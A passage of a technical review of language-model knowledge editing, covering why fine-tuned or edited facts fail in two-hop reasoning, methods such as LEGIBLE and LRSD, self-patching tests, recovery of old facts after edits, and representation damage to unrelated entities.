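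### Which target makes the fact usable?

Unlike fine-tuning, LEGIBLE trains on extra phrases, at a chosen layer, with a strong pull towards some vector. To isolate the effect of the vector, Shi changed only that vector. The scores are for the same 213 questions and give the range over the three models.

| Target for the bridge state | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model's state when it reads the new entity (LEGIBLE) | 62–71 |
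| State just before the model repeats the entity's name | 49–67 |
| Model's state when the prompt contains the new fact | 25–32 |
| Input embedding of the new entity | 25–27 |
| Output embedding of the new entity | 22–23 |
| Original model's state when it reads an unrelated entity | 15–23 |

A token's input embedding is the vector with which it enters the first layer, and its output embedding is the direction in the last layer that raises its score. Pulling the bridge towards the output embedding amounts to training the model to predict "Japan" after the phrase, and it works worse than plain fine-tuning. Two related losses that Balesni and colleagues had proposed, one based on the logit lens and one on input embeddings, also did not improve performance on these questions.

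The second row complicates the contrast between a state that produces a word and a state that the next step can use. To get that target, Shi gave the model a list in which the line "Name: Japan" comes before an unfinished "Name:", and took the state at the end. The model's next word from this state is "Japan" in 99 to 100 per cent of cases, yet the state also works well as a bridge, so one state can evidently do both. The vector that fails is one that raises the word's score but carries little else about the country.

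The failure in the third row is surprising because models usually answer such questions well when the new fact is in the prompt. They probably succeed then because attention can read the word "Japan" directly, so the state at "Hart" never has to become a representation of Japan. Shi's measurements agree with this, since a bridge trained towards that state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 36 to 44 per cent of the reading window.

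The same share of the window can be used to compare all the methods in the study. Its correlation with accuracy on the 213 questions is 0.95 over 18 trained versions of Qwen2.5. Over 14 versions of the other two models, it is 0.84 for Llama-3 and 0.89 for Qwen3. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the versions are LEGIBLE itself with a different weight or target, chosen to vary the bridge state. The versions with different weights are more useful as a dose-response test. As the weight w rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, accuracy on Qwen2.5 rises from 30 to 51, 63, 66 and 71 per cent, then levels off, at 69 per cent when w is 10.

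Methods that do not target the reading state provide a more independent check. When fine-tuning, CaKE or the logit-lens loss had left the bridge closer to the new entity in most of the window, the models answered 36 to 45 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 14 to 24 per cent on the remaining questions. This is still a correlation, and how well known a country is could contribute to it, since a model may represent a well-known country more distinctly and also know more about it. AlphaEdit, which also does not target the reading state, leaves the bridge closer to the new entity in 68 per cent of the window on Qwen2.5 and reaches 53 per cent accuracy. LEGIBLE achieves about the same accuracy with the weight at 0.1, where the share is 67 per cent.

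### Other facts and a larger model

MQuAKE's edits replace facts the model had already learned. Balesni and colleagues instead add semi-synthetic facts that link fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". Answering the two-hop test question also requires a second fact that the model had already learned about Scala, such as who created it. In their experiments, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99 per cent of the added facts after fine-tuning and about 65 per cent of the second facts, but answered only about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions.

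Shi repeated this test with 18 sets of 20 facts, training on all 20 facts in a set at once, and also ran RippleEdits and tested a 14-billion-parameter model. For the semi-synthetic facts, the reference score is the accuracy when the question names the real entity. For the 14B model, it is the accuracy with its own facts.

| Test | Model | Fine-tuning (%) | LEGIBLE (%) | Reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
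| RippleEdits, Compositionality I | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 63 | – |
| RippleEdits, Compositionality I | Llama-3-8B | 26 | 49 | – |
| RippleEdits, Compositionality I | Qwen3-8B | 28 | 56 | – |
| Semi-synthetic facts | Llama-3-8B | 17 | 49 | 67 |
| Semi-synthetic facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 41 | 66 |
| MQuAKE, first-hop edits | Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 78 | 61 |

Before any training, the two models answered 8 and 9 per cent of the semi-synthetic questions correctly by guessing, so fine-tuning barely improved Qwen2.5's accuracy. The models had learned no earlier facts that conflicted with the new ones, so such conflict can't fully explain the failure, even if it worsens it in MQuAKE.

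The 14B model was better than the 7B model at using both its own facts and fine-tuned ones, but the gap between the two kinds of fact was about the same, at 23 points for the 14B model and 24 for the 7B. Nobody has yet run these tests on models that chain facts as well as GPT-6 Astra does.

The improvement is smaller on a harder data set, Controlled RippleEdit, where each fictional subject has relations to three real entities. There, LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 8 to 34 per cent on one part of the test and from 4 to 21 per cent on another, but most answers were still wrong.

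### Do facts from pretraining have the same flaw?

If LEGIBLE makes inserted facts more usable than those the model learned in pretraining, the pretrained facts should have room for improvement too. Shi tested this by using LEGIBLE to train Qwen2.5-7B on true first-hop facts it had already learned in pretraining. Each test question combined one of these facts with a second-hop fact that the model also knew but that was not in the extra training. The model answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly before this training and 89 per cent after it.

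Plain fine-tuning on the same true sentences lowered the score to 57 per cent. The sentences in this control contained nothing new or false, so repeating a known fact until the model recited it perfectly was enough to make the fact less useful for the next step.

On the original MQuAKE chains, this kind of rehearsal lowered accuracy by less, from 54 to 46 per cent. That 8-point drop is a third of the 24-point drop that followed when fine-tuning changed the fact. The comparison is loose, because this experiment used example answers in the prompt and a language model as judge, but it suggests that changing a fact lowers accuracy more than fine-tuning alone does.

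Shi also attributes failures with pretrained facts to the same cause, arguing that pretraining, too, stores many facts as words to output. The evidence for this is weaker. For 1,302 works whose author Qwen2.5 could output, the logit lens ranked the author among its top ten tokens in 78 per cent of cases at the end of "was written by", but in at most 0.1 per cent at the bridge position of a two-hop question. However, the logit lens can miss information that is present, and Biran and colleagues often found the bridge entity with Patchscopes. Patching the author's state into the bridge at layer 8 raised two-hop accuracy from 27 to 39 per cent, so the model still failed most of the questions even with a good bridge state.

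### Evidence from other experiments

Shi published the study alone in November 2026, and no other group appears to have replicated or disputed it yet. Several studies with different models support parts of it.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found a parallel with one-hop questions. They first trained one model on facts in five forms, such as "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", and another on the same facts as plain statements. Both models then learned new facts from identical statements. They could complete those statements almost equally well, but differed sharply on the other forms. The researchers then altered the hidden state just before the answer, only while the model was learning the new facts, and this changed which facts it could retrieve later. So the state in which a model learns a fact can determine what will retrieve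 it, as Shi's account requires, although these experiments did not involve a second hop.

Small transformers trained from scratch give more direct evidence about bridges. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an eight-layer model learned artificial facts and some of their two-hop combinations. The researchers replaced the bridge state in a two-hop question with the state that the same entity produced in a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. As training continued, the model still answered correctly after the swap increasingly often, and its accuracy on unseen two-hop questions rose at the same time. The model learned to combine facts as it came to represent an entity the same way across contexts.

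*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) adds that decoding a bridge entity from the hidden states is not enough for reasoning across hops. Early in training, the entity was already decodable, but questions with the same bridge entity produced widely scattered states. These states clustered only when the model began to reason across hops. This matches the failure of the logit-lens loss in Shi's tests. That loss makes the bridge easier to decode but does not make its hidden state resemble the state for the named entity.

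*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a simplified case, in which an idealised transformer learns facts from A to B and from B to C. If training also includes identity examples, which link each B to itself, the model learns to represent B as an output much as it represents B as an input, and it can get from A to C. Without those examples, it still learns both facts perfectly, but its two representations of B remain nearly orthogonal and it fails the two-hop question. The theorem holds only for this artificial data and training procedure. In real pretraining data, "Japan" appears very often both at the end of one statement and at the start of another, which may be why fine-tuned facts sometimes do work as a first hop.

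The small models also show where Shi's remedy would stop working. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the failures that remained at the end of training came from the upper layers, not from the bridge. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers trained those layers on single facts presented as pairs of hidden states. This problem doesn't arise in Shi's tests because the second hop always starts from an entity the model knew before the edit, such as Japan. For an invented company, the sentence "This is about" followed by the company's name would give LEGIBLE a target containing almost no information.

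The best remedy may depend on this difference. A method by Dai and colleagues that pulls a middle layer towards a later one nearly doubled chaining accuracy on two Qwen2.5 models when both facts were new. But on Shi's questions, where the bridge entity was already known, it did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three models.

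## Is the fact missing, or is it stored where reasoning cannot reach it?

Dai and colleagues based that method on their view that the problem is a retrieval failure. They think fine-tuning leaves a usable form of the fact in the network, but in layers where the next reasoning step doesn't retrieve it. If the problem were a storage failure, moving information between layers would achieve nothing.

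In principle, an experimenter can distinguish the two cases by trying to get the right answer out of the model without adding information. Stating Lena Hart's new citizenship in the prompt adds information, and so does Shi's patch. Letting the model write out its steps does not, and neither does moving one of its own hidden states to another layer. If a manipulation that adds no information produces the right answer, the information was already in the model. If it fails, another manipulation might still have worked, so it is hard to prove that the fact is missing.

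### What the available tests can show

| Test | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The model produces the new object after this wording | Whether a further step inside the network can use the fact |
| Chain of thought | The model can state the fact and then use its own text | Whether the weights hold more than a tendency to say the word |
| Patching within one model | Some hidden state can lead to the answer from a different layer | Whether the model lacked access or only layers, and whether luck played a part |
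| Probing | A classifier can tell right answers from wrong ones by the hidden states | Whether the model's own later layers use that signal |

A model that answers correctly with chain of thought may still not have stored the fact in a form its later layers can use. Suppose the weights hold only a tendency to output "Japan" after Lena Hart's name. The model can still write "Japan", read the word back as text and name the emperor, even though no later layer could use the fact within a single forward pass.

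Failing the test is also hard to interpret. In Dai and colleagues' biomedical experiment, Qwen2.5-7B recalled almost every inserted fact, so it should have answered nearly every chaining question correctly if it wrote out both steps properly. But it failed most of them with chain of thought. Besides the strict scoring, training on short answers may have weakened the model's tendency to work in steps.

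*Inside-Out* (2025) measures a model's knowledge of a question by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words, or from a probe of its intermediate computations. Models held more knowledge internally than they expressed, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. In some cases the correct answer scored higher in every pair on the internal measure, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

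A probe may, however, learn to spot correct answers by their wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes of the hidden states in the usual set-up, where the model generates the answers. To rule out such cues, the researchers built a task about an ant walking on a grid, in which the wording of the proposed final position gives no hint of whether it is right. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.50 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe found almost nothing. So a model can hold knowledge that its output doesn't show, but without a control of this kind, a probe's score is only weak evidence about what is stored.

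Multiple-choice questions are a cruder check, since a model may pick out an answer that it can't produce. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a specialised field lowered a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, from 65 to 44 per cent. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MedMCQA and MMLU, stayed level or rose slightly. This suggests that the model had trouble recalling facts more than that it had lost them, but the tests cover different facts, so the results don't show that it could still pick out the TriviaQA answers it had stopped giving.

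### Moving a hidden state within the same model

Self-patching, as used by Dai and colleagues, comes closest to the test the definition calls for. In one example, the question is "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?", the bridge entity is IGFBP3, and the answer is mecasermin.

1. They run the fine-tuned model on the question and save the hidden states at "embryo", the entity that the chain starts from, after every layer.
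2. They pick a source layer and a target layer, for example 21 and 14.
3. They run the same question again, but after layer 14 they replace the state at "embryo" with the one saved from layer 21. The remaining layers then run as usual.
4. They check whether the model now answers "mecasermin".
5. They repeat this for every pair of layers. The results form a square map, and its diagonal, where source and target are the same layer, is the unpatched model.
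6. In a separate set of runs, each trained on the facts for a single question, they draw new maps as training goes on.

Before the model has memorised the facts, hardly any patch helps. Around the epoch when it memorises them, a region of successful patches appears away from the diagonal and grows with further training. In some runs the region reaches the diagonal, which means that the model answers correctly without a patch, while in others it stops before reaching it.

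In 73 per cent of the 26 LLaMA-3.1-8B runs and 63 per cent of the 43 Qwen2.5-7B runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch already restored the answer fully at the moment of memorisation. The unpatched models did as well in 12 and 5 per cent of these runs, respectively.

Dai and colleagues attribute the stall to the training loss, which falls almost to zero once the model can recite the facts, so training stops spreading the information any further. The training curves for the academic facts fit this explanation. Two Qwen models had memorised over 95 per cent of the facts by epochs 12 to 16, but their chaining accuracy never rose above 0.10 after epoch 5 and ended at 0.05 after 50 epochs.

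With 1,000 facts inserted at once, the best patch raised accuracy on biomedical chaining questions from 0.08–0.18 to 0.32–0.54 across six models. On academic questions, accuracy reached only 0.18–0.31. Self-patching recovered 24 to 48 per cent of the biomedical failures and 11 to 26 per cent of the academic ones, so most failures remained even with a free choice of layers. The remaining failures may be storage failures, or they may need a patch at several positions at once, which the scan didn't try.

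### How much of the recovery is luck?

The pair of layers that works may differ from question to question, so a 28-layer model gets 784 attempts at each question. Dai and colleagues also patched in the state of an entity from an unrelated question, to see what disturbance alone does. The table gives accuracy on the biomedical chaining questions.

| Model | No patch | Chain of thought | Unrelated state | Model's own state |
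|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.13 | – | 0.21 | 0.40 |

For the control, Dai and colleagues wrote the unrelated state only into the layer it came from, which allowed 28 attempts in a 28-layer model instead of 784.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, unrelated states recovered about 8 per cent of the failed questions in 28 attempts. As a rough estimate, if all attempts were independent, 28 times as many would recover 1 − (1 − 0.08)²⁸, or about 90 per cent. The model's own states recovered only 39 per cent, so the attempts are clearly far from independent, as expected, since neighbouring layers hold similar states. But given how the control was run, luck could account for anything from a fifth of the recoveries to all of them.

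The control looks even worse on intersection questions, where unrelated states produced between 31 and 65 per cent of the improvement that the model's own states did, with only a small fraction as many attempts.

Other results make it unlikely that luck explains every recovery. Dai and colleagues compared patches at different positions on about 500 questions that Qwen2.5-7B kept failing after memorising the facts. Patching the starting entity recovered 64 per cent, patching the last token 40 per cent and patching a random position 14 per cent. If every position got the same scan of layer pairs, the random position is a fairer control than the unrelated states, and luck accounts for roughly a fifth of the recoveries from patching the starting entity. Lucky recoveries were also easy to get in these runs, because each model had trained on the facts for only one question. A disturbance that stopped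 it from saying "IGFBP3" left "mecasermin" as the obvious alternative.

In a further check, the state at "embryo" in the training question about the first fact was patched into the chaining question. Over all pairs of different layers, the success rates correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinary self-patching, so the useful state also forms when the model answers the direct question. The cleanest control would be to choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half.

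### What a recovery means

Back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier one, adds no facts, but it does add computation, as Biran and colleagues point out. So even when it genuinely recovers the correct answer, the fact may have been stored where reasoning could not reach it, or the model may have had access to the fact but run out of layers in which to use it.

Facts learned in pretraining also have this problem. Back-patching repaired about a third to two thirds of the failures on those facts, at least as much as self-patching repairs with inserted ones. Liu and colleagues found that unedited Llama3-8B failed 52 per cent of the MQuAKE questions for which it could recall each individual fact, while GPT-J failed 67 per cent. Self-patching is therefore good evidence that some failures are retrieval failures, but not that fine-tuning causes them.

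The most effective source layers formed two groups, one late and one early, and patches from both worked best when inserted in the middle of the network. A shortage of layers doesn't explain the early group, because moving an early state to the middle skips layers instead of repeating them. Dai and colleagues infer that the needed information sits in both early and late layers but not in the middle ones that reasoning depends on. The skipped layers might instead do harm, for instance by turning the state at "embryo" into a preparation for outputting "IGFBP3". Either explanation would account for the success of the early patches.

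### Training the middle layer to match a later one

Nobody can use self-patching to answer real questions, since picking the right pair of layers requires knowing the answer. LRSD (layer-wise representation self-distillation) tries to build the same effect into training. While the model learns a fact, an extra loss pulls the subject's hidden state in a middle layer towards its state in a later layer:

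L = L_answer + λ · average over i of ‖h_mid,i − h_late,i‖² / ‖h_late,i‖².

Here i runs over the tokens of the subject's name, and L_answer is the usual loss on the answer. Training treats h_late as a fixed target, so the extra term changes only the layers up to the middle one. Dai and colleagues put the middle layer at half the network's depth and the late layer at three quarters. The training data contains no two-hop questions, and activations are not patched at test time. The table gives accuracy on biomedical chaining questions, averaged over three runs and the last 20 of 50 epochs.

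| Model | Plain fine-tuning | LRSD, λ = 0.1 | LRSD, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.096 | 0.138 | 0.187 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.157 |

LRSD beat plain fine-tuning in all 12 paired runs at both weights, and recall of the inserted facts stayed at 98 per cent or above. Accuracy also kept rising after memorisation was complete, which supports the explanation of the stall. Applying the same loss to the tokens before the subject's name gave no improvement, so an extra gradient alone isn't enough.

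LRSD improves modestly on plain fine-tuning. It closes about a fifth of the gap to the best self-patch on the two Qwen models and less than a tenth on the LLaMA models. Part of that gap is due to chance, so the true share is somewhat higher.

More surprisingly, accuracy stayed this low even though the loss worked as intended. On the chaining questions, training reduced the relative distance between the two layers from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001. If a mismatch between late and middle layers were the main cause, accuracy should have risen more. The loss may also be easy to minimize without moving useful information down. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so the distance measures how much the layers between the middle and the later one add, relative to the size of the result. A model can therefore shrink the distance by making the middle state so large that later additions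 hardly count.

The direction of the pull mattered less than the diagnosis suggests. In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 0.153, and the reverse gave 0.159. The second result could reflect the early group of source layers, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 ruined even recall of the inserted facts.

### Shi's test of the same method

Shi ran LRSD with its released settings on the first-hop edits from MQuAKE. The table compares LRSD with plain fine-tuning. Both retained-fact columns include only facts that the unedited model knew.

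| Model | Method | Two-hop questions correct (%) | Neighbouring facts kept (%) | Unrelated facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LRSD | 23 | 16 | 55 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning | 30 | 26 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | LRSD | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 30 | 33 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | LRSD | 25 | 14 | 47 |

LRSD may be no worse than plain fine-tuning on the two Qwen models, where the confidence intervals for two-hop accuracy overlap. On Llama-3, LRSD is clearly worse, and the model has lost almost everything else it was tested on. That model still answered 67 per cent of a broader set of two-hop questions correctly, against 68 per cent after plain fine-tuning. But in about three quarters of that set the answer is the inserted object itself, so a model can score well by repeating it.

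The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Dai and colleagues checked whether the model still recalled the inserted facts, but not whether it kept its other knowledge, so their models may have suffered similar damage. They also tested LRSD only on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while Shi tested only models with 7 to 8 billion.

The more important difference is what the model has to learn. Dai and colleagues insert both facts of a chain, a combination that Balesni and colleagues found especially hard. The extra loss then acts on "embryo" while the model learns the first fact and on "IGFBP3" while it learns the second, so the two can adapt to each other. In Shi's test only the first fact is new. The second, such as who heads the Japanese state, has been in the weights since pretraining, and the layers that retrieve it rely on a state that resembles the one for Japan. LRSD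 pulls the state at "Hart" towards a later layer's state at the same token, but nothing in the loss makes that later state resemble the one for Japan.

The number of facts probably matters too. Shi trains a separate LoRA for each edit, on a single subject. Training can then reduce the extra loss through a crude change that affects every name, and LRSD has no term to protect other subjects. With hundreds of subjects in one LoRA, such a change would have to leave them distinct enough for the model to recall a different fact about each. Running LRSD on the same model with one new fact and then with two would show how much each difference contributes, but neither study did this.

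### Facts that large models hold but fail to recall

Dai and colleagues' experiments and Shi's test of LRSD used models with at most about 8 billion parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked a related question about much larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They studied facts from pretraining. Because they could not look inside most of the models, they defined storage by the models' behaviour.

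Their benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, they show the model the article's text up to the point where the name appears, about 100 words on average, and have it continue or answer a question. To test knowledge, they ask four short questions without that text, two in each direction, such as "Who was the bassist?" and "Which band did he form?" For each question q, the model answers eight times, and its grade g(q) is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong. With E the two storage tasks and Q the four questions, a fact is

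- encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E;
- known if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent. When they answered without reasoning first, GPT-5 could not recall some of the facts it had encoded, amounting to 34 per cent of all facts, and the figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 26 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, but the share that it had encoded and could not recall rose.

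The definitions widen the gap between encoded and known facts. A fact counts as "encoded" after one success in two attempts, but as "known" only after four out of four, including the reversed questions. GPT-5 answered both forward questions correctly for 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded. The article text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues picked facts that are hard to guess. Still, encoding in the strongest models remains nearly complete when the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.99.

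In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Each question needs only one fact, so reasoning probably helped the models find the fact rather than deduce it. Merely asking for chain of thought worked less well. It made the Gemma models more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to succeed consistently. This is another reason not to read too much into the weak chain-of-thought scores of small fine-tuned models.

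By this definition, nearly every inserted fact in Dai and colleagues' experiments would count as encoded, since the models answered correctly when asked the training question again. But a fact would also count as encoded if the model had only learned to say "IGFBP3" after "embryo". Calderon and colleagues' test can therefore show that a fact is somewhere in the weights, but it doesn't show that a second reasoning step could use it.

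Their results on rare facts are the closest parallel to inserted facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, and recalled 85 per cent of those it had encoded. For the least visited fifth, it encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts and recalled 63 per cent of those it had encoded. An inserted fact is rarer still, because the model is usually given it in only one sentence and a few paraphrases.

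## What happens to the old fact and to other entities after an edit?

An edit that changes Lena Hart's citizenship from Italian to Japanese should stop the model from treating her as Italian and leave other people's citizenships alone. However, the old fact usually stays in the network, and a suitable prompt can bring it back. The edit can also distort how the model represents unrelated entities.

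One reason is that ROME changes only one layer. If Hase and colleagues are right that information about a subject accumulates over many layers, much of the information that pointed to Italy remains after the edit, and the new value only has to outweigh it.

### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. In their example, an edited model correctly names Donald Trump as US president, but names Joe Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They also tried starting the prompt with a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, or with the old answer repeated several times. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which Llama-3-8B gave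 the old answer after edits to CounterFact facts.

| Method | Wikipedia summary first | Repeated old answer first | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| PMET | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

On the plain prompts, the new answer was more probable than the old one in every AlphaEdit case and in at least 95 per cent of PMET cases.

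Xie and colleagues chose cases in which this problem had already appeared, so their figures don't show how common it is. According to their appendix, they took facts that the unedited model knew, edited them with ROME, added the prefixes and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results. AlphaEdit's 73 per cent is therefore a rate among cases in which at least one of three other methods had already failed. It shows that the weakness carries over from one method to another, but the rate among all edits is probably much lower. Even among the selected cases, AlphaEdit's rate ranged from 23 to 73 per cent across three models and two data sets.

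Without a prefix, models give the old answer less often. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that, after a single update, Qwen3-4B still gave the old answer to ordinary paraphrases of CounterFact questions 8.6 per cent of the time with MEMIT and 9.8 per cent with LoRA.

Copying may also explain some of the prefixes' effect. Language models tend to repeat words from the prompt, so several mentions of "Joe Biden" could make that name more likely even in a model that had never linked him to the presidency. Researchers could measure how much copying contributes by testing a prefix that repeats a third, equally wrong name.

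### How the prefix changes the answer

Xie and colleagues traced the effect by running each edited model with and without the prefix, then patching hidden states from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time. Patching the last token of the subject's name mattered mostly in early layers, where it made the new answer less probable. Patching the last token of the prompt mattered in later layers, where the old answer became more probable than the new one.

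Logit lens results were consistent with this. With the prefix, the new answer was weaker at the subject's name in roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama-3-8B, but the old answer still ranked below it throughout the early layers. The old answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt, where some attention layers raised its probability and the MLPs did not.

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. The researchers switched off the heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

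A further test examined what the heads write. A head multiplies its input x by an output matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple parts:

Wx = Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ.

Each uᵢ is a fixed direction in which the head can write, and σᵢ(vᵢᵀx) is how strongly it writes in that direction for this input. The researchers picked the 5 or 10 per cent of directions whose removal most reduced the old answer's probability. In one head in layer 27, these directions alone placed the old answer among the top five tokens in 64 to 72 per cent of cases, and the new answer in about 4 per cent. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the old answer. Removing the directions during a normal run is a better test. With 10 per cent removed, the old answer's probability fell modestly, from 61 to 49 per cent.

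The heads could still simply be copying the old answer from the prefix. A parallel test on unlearning, which trains a model to forget facts, is less open to that objection. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget facts about 50 subjects, then searched for strings of tokens that made it answer questions it now refused. Such a string doesn't have to contain the answer. Late attention heads again carried the forgotten answer, and removing the top 10 per cent of directions lowered its probability from 54 to 29 per cent. However, this result is based on only 50 questions, all chosen because the search had succeeded.

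### Undoing an edit without knowing the fact

Experiments that restore the old fact without using any information about the edited fact give better evidence that the old one survives. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split the edited matrix into its singular components and deleted the largest ones, assuming that a strong edit would be concentrated there. Deleting up to 15 components brought back the model's original next token for as many as 94 per cent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80 per cent in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

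Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that zeroes the same 4.5 to 15 per cent of weights in an edited matrix, whichever fact was edited. On ROME and MEMIT edits not used to train it, the mask made the old object more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 per cent of cases, and the top answer matched the original model's in 60 to 78 per cent. A mask trained on other facts can't supply the right old answers, so those answers must still be in the network.

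Holmov and colleagues think that edits work by drawing attention away from the old fact. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the model towards the new object about 35 times as strongly as it normally pushes towards a true one. Later attention layers amplified this signal, while later MLPs contributed much as before. A mask removed the amplification, and when it was already active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

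They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them, and that this is why edits fail to propagate. The reversals are good evidence of suppression, but the experiments used direct questions about single facts, so they didn't test whether suppression explains the failure to propagate. That explanation fits second-hop edits, where the question never triggers the new signal and the old fact remains available to answer it. It fits first-hop edits less well, because AlphaEdit, a closely related method, made new facts almost as useful for the next step as the model's own facts.

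The old answer doesn't always return when an edit disappears. In an example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an edit changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After later training removed the edit, the model answered "London".

Fine-tuning can leave the old fact in place too. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as which drug cures a fictional disease, and then trained them on the same sentences with a new answer. The models almost stopped giving the old answer, but when asked whether it was correct, they could still say yes while also accepting the new one. The training text never said that the old answer had become false. Shi's measurements are consistent with this, since in most two-hop questions the bridge state was still closer to the old entity after fine-tuning.

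### Damage to entities that should not change

Edits can also harm facts about other entities. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* examines this in a small model trained on facts with a simple, known structure. The researchers arranged 2,048 entities in three independent, randomly ordered circles. In each circle, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four places away in either direction. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, leaving out some that the model could infer from others. The model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts it had seen and inferred the omitted ones about as well, and its hidden states formed a ring.

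They then used ROME to change one fact, so that an entity's neighbour became another entity d places away from the correct one. To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖.

Each D is a table of pairwise distances, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If every distance doubled, R would be 1. If every hidden state moved by the same vector, R would be 0, because the distances would stay the same.

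The table shows the damage to a circle that the edit did not involve and that the editing method was not set to protect. Accuracy loss is the drop in direct recall, in percentage points, and R is relative to its value at distance 1.

| Edit distance d | ROME: relative R | ROME: accuracy lost | MEMIT: accuracy lost | AlphaEdit: accuracy lost | PMET: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
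| 2 | 11.9 | 67.0 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 76.1 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 44.3 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 77.9 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 52.7 |

Replacing a neighbour with the next entity along does little harm, but replacing it with the entity after that ruins most of the model's knowledge. At greater distances, R grows slowly with ROME and hardly at all with MEMIT and PMET. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points with ROME. Across these edits, R and accuracy were closely correlated (r² = 0.905).

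The size of the damage probably doesn't carry over to large models. The small transformer fits 2,048 entities into hidden states of only 24 dimensions, so almost any change to one entity affects others, whereas large models have thousands of dimensions. The experiment also doesn't prove that distortion causes the errors, as the researchers acknowledge. A new answer farther from the old one may require a larger weight change, which would increase both the distortion and the errors.

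The researchers found weaker versions of the effect in ordinary language models. Llama-3-8B represents the months of the year roughly as a ring, and the researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. They also edited GPT-2 XL to move 25 cities to other countries. Choosing the country furthest from the original in the model's representation caused on average only 15 per cent more distortion than choosing the nearest.

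### When other facts are only hidden

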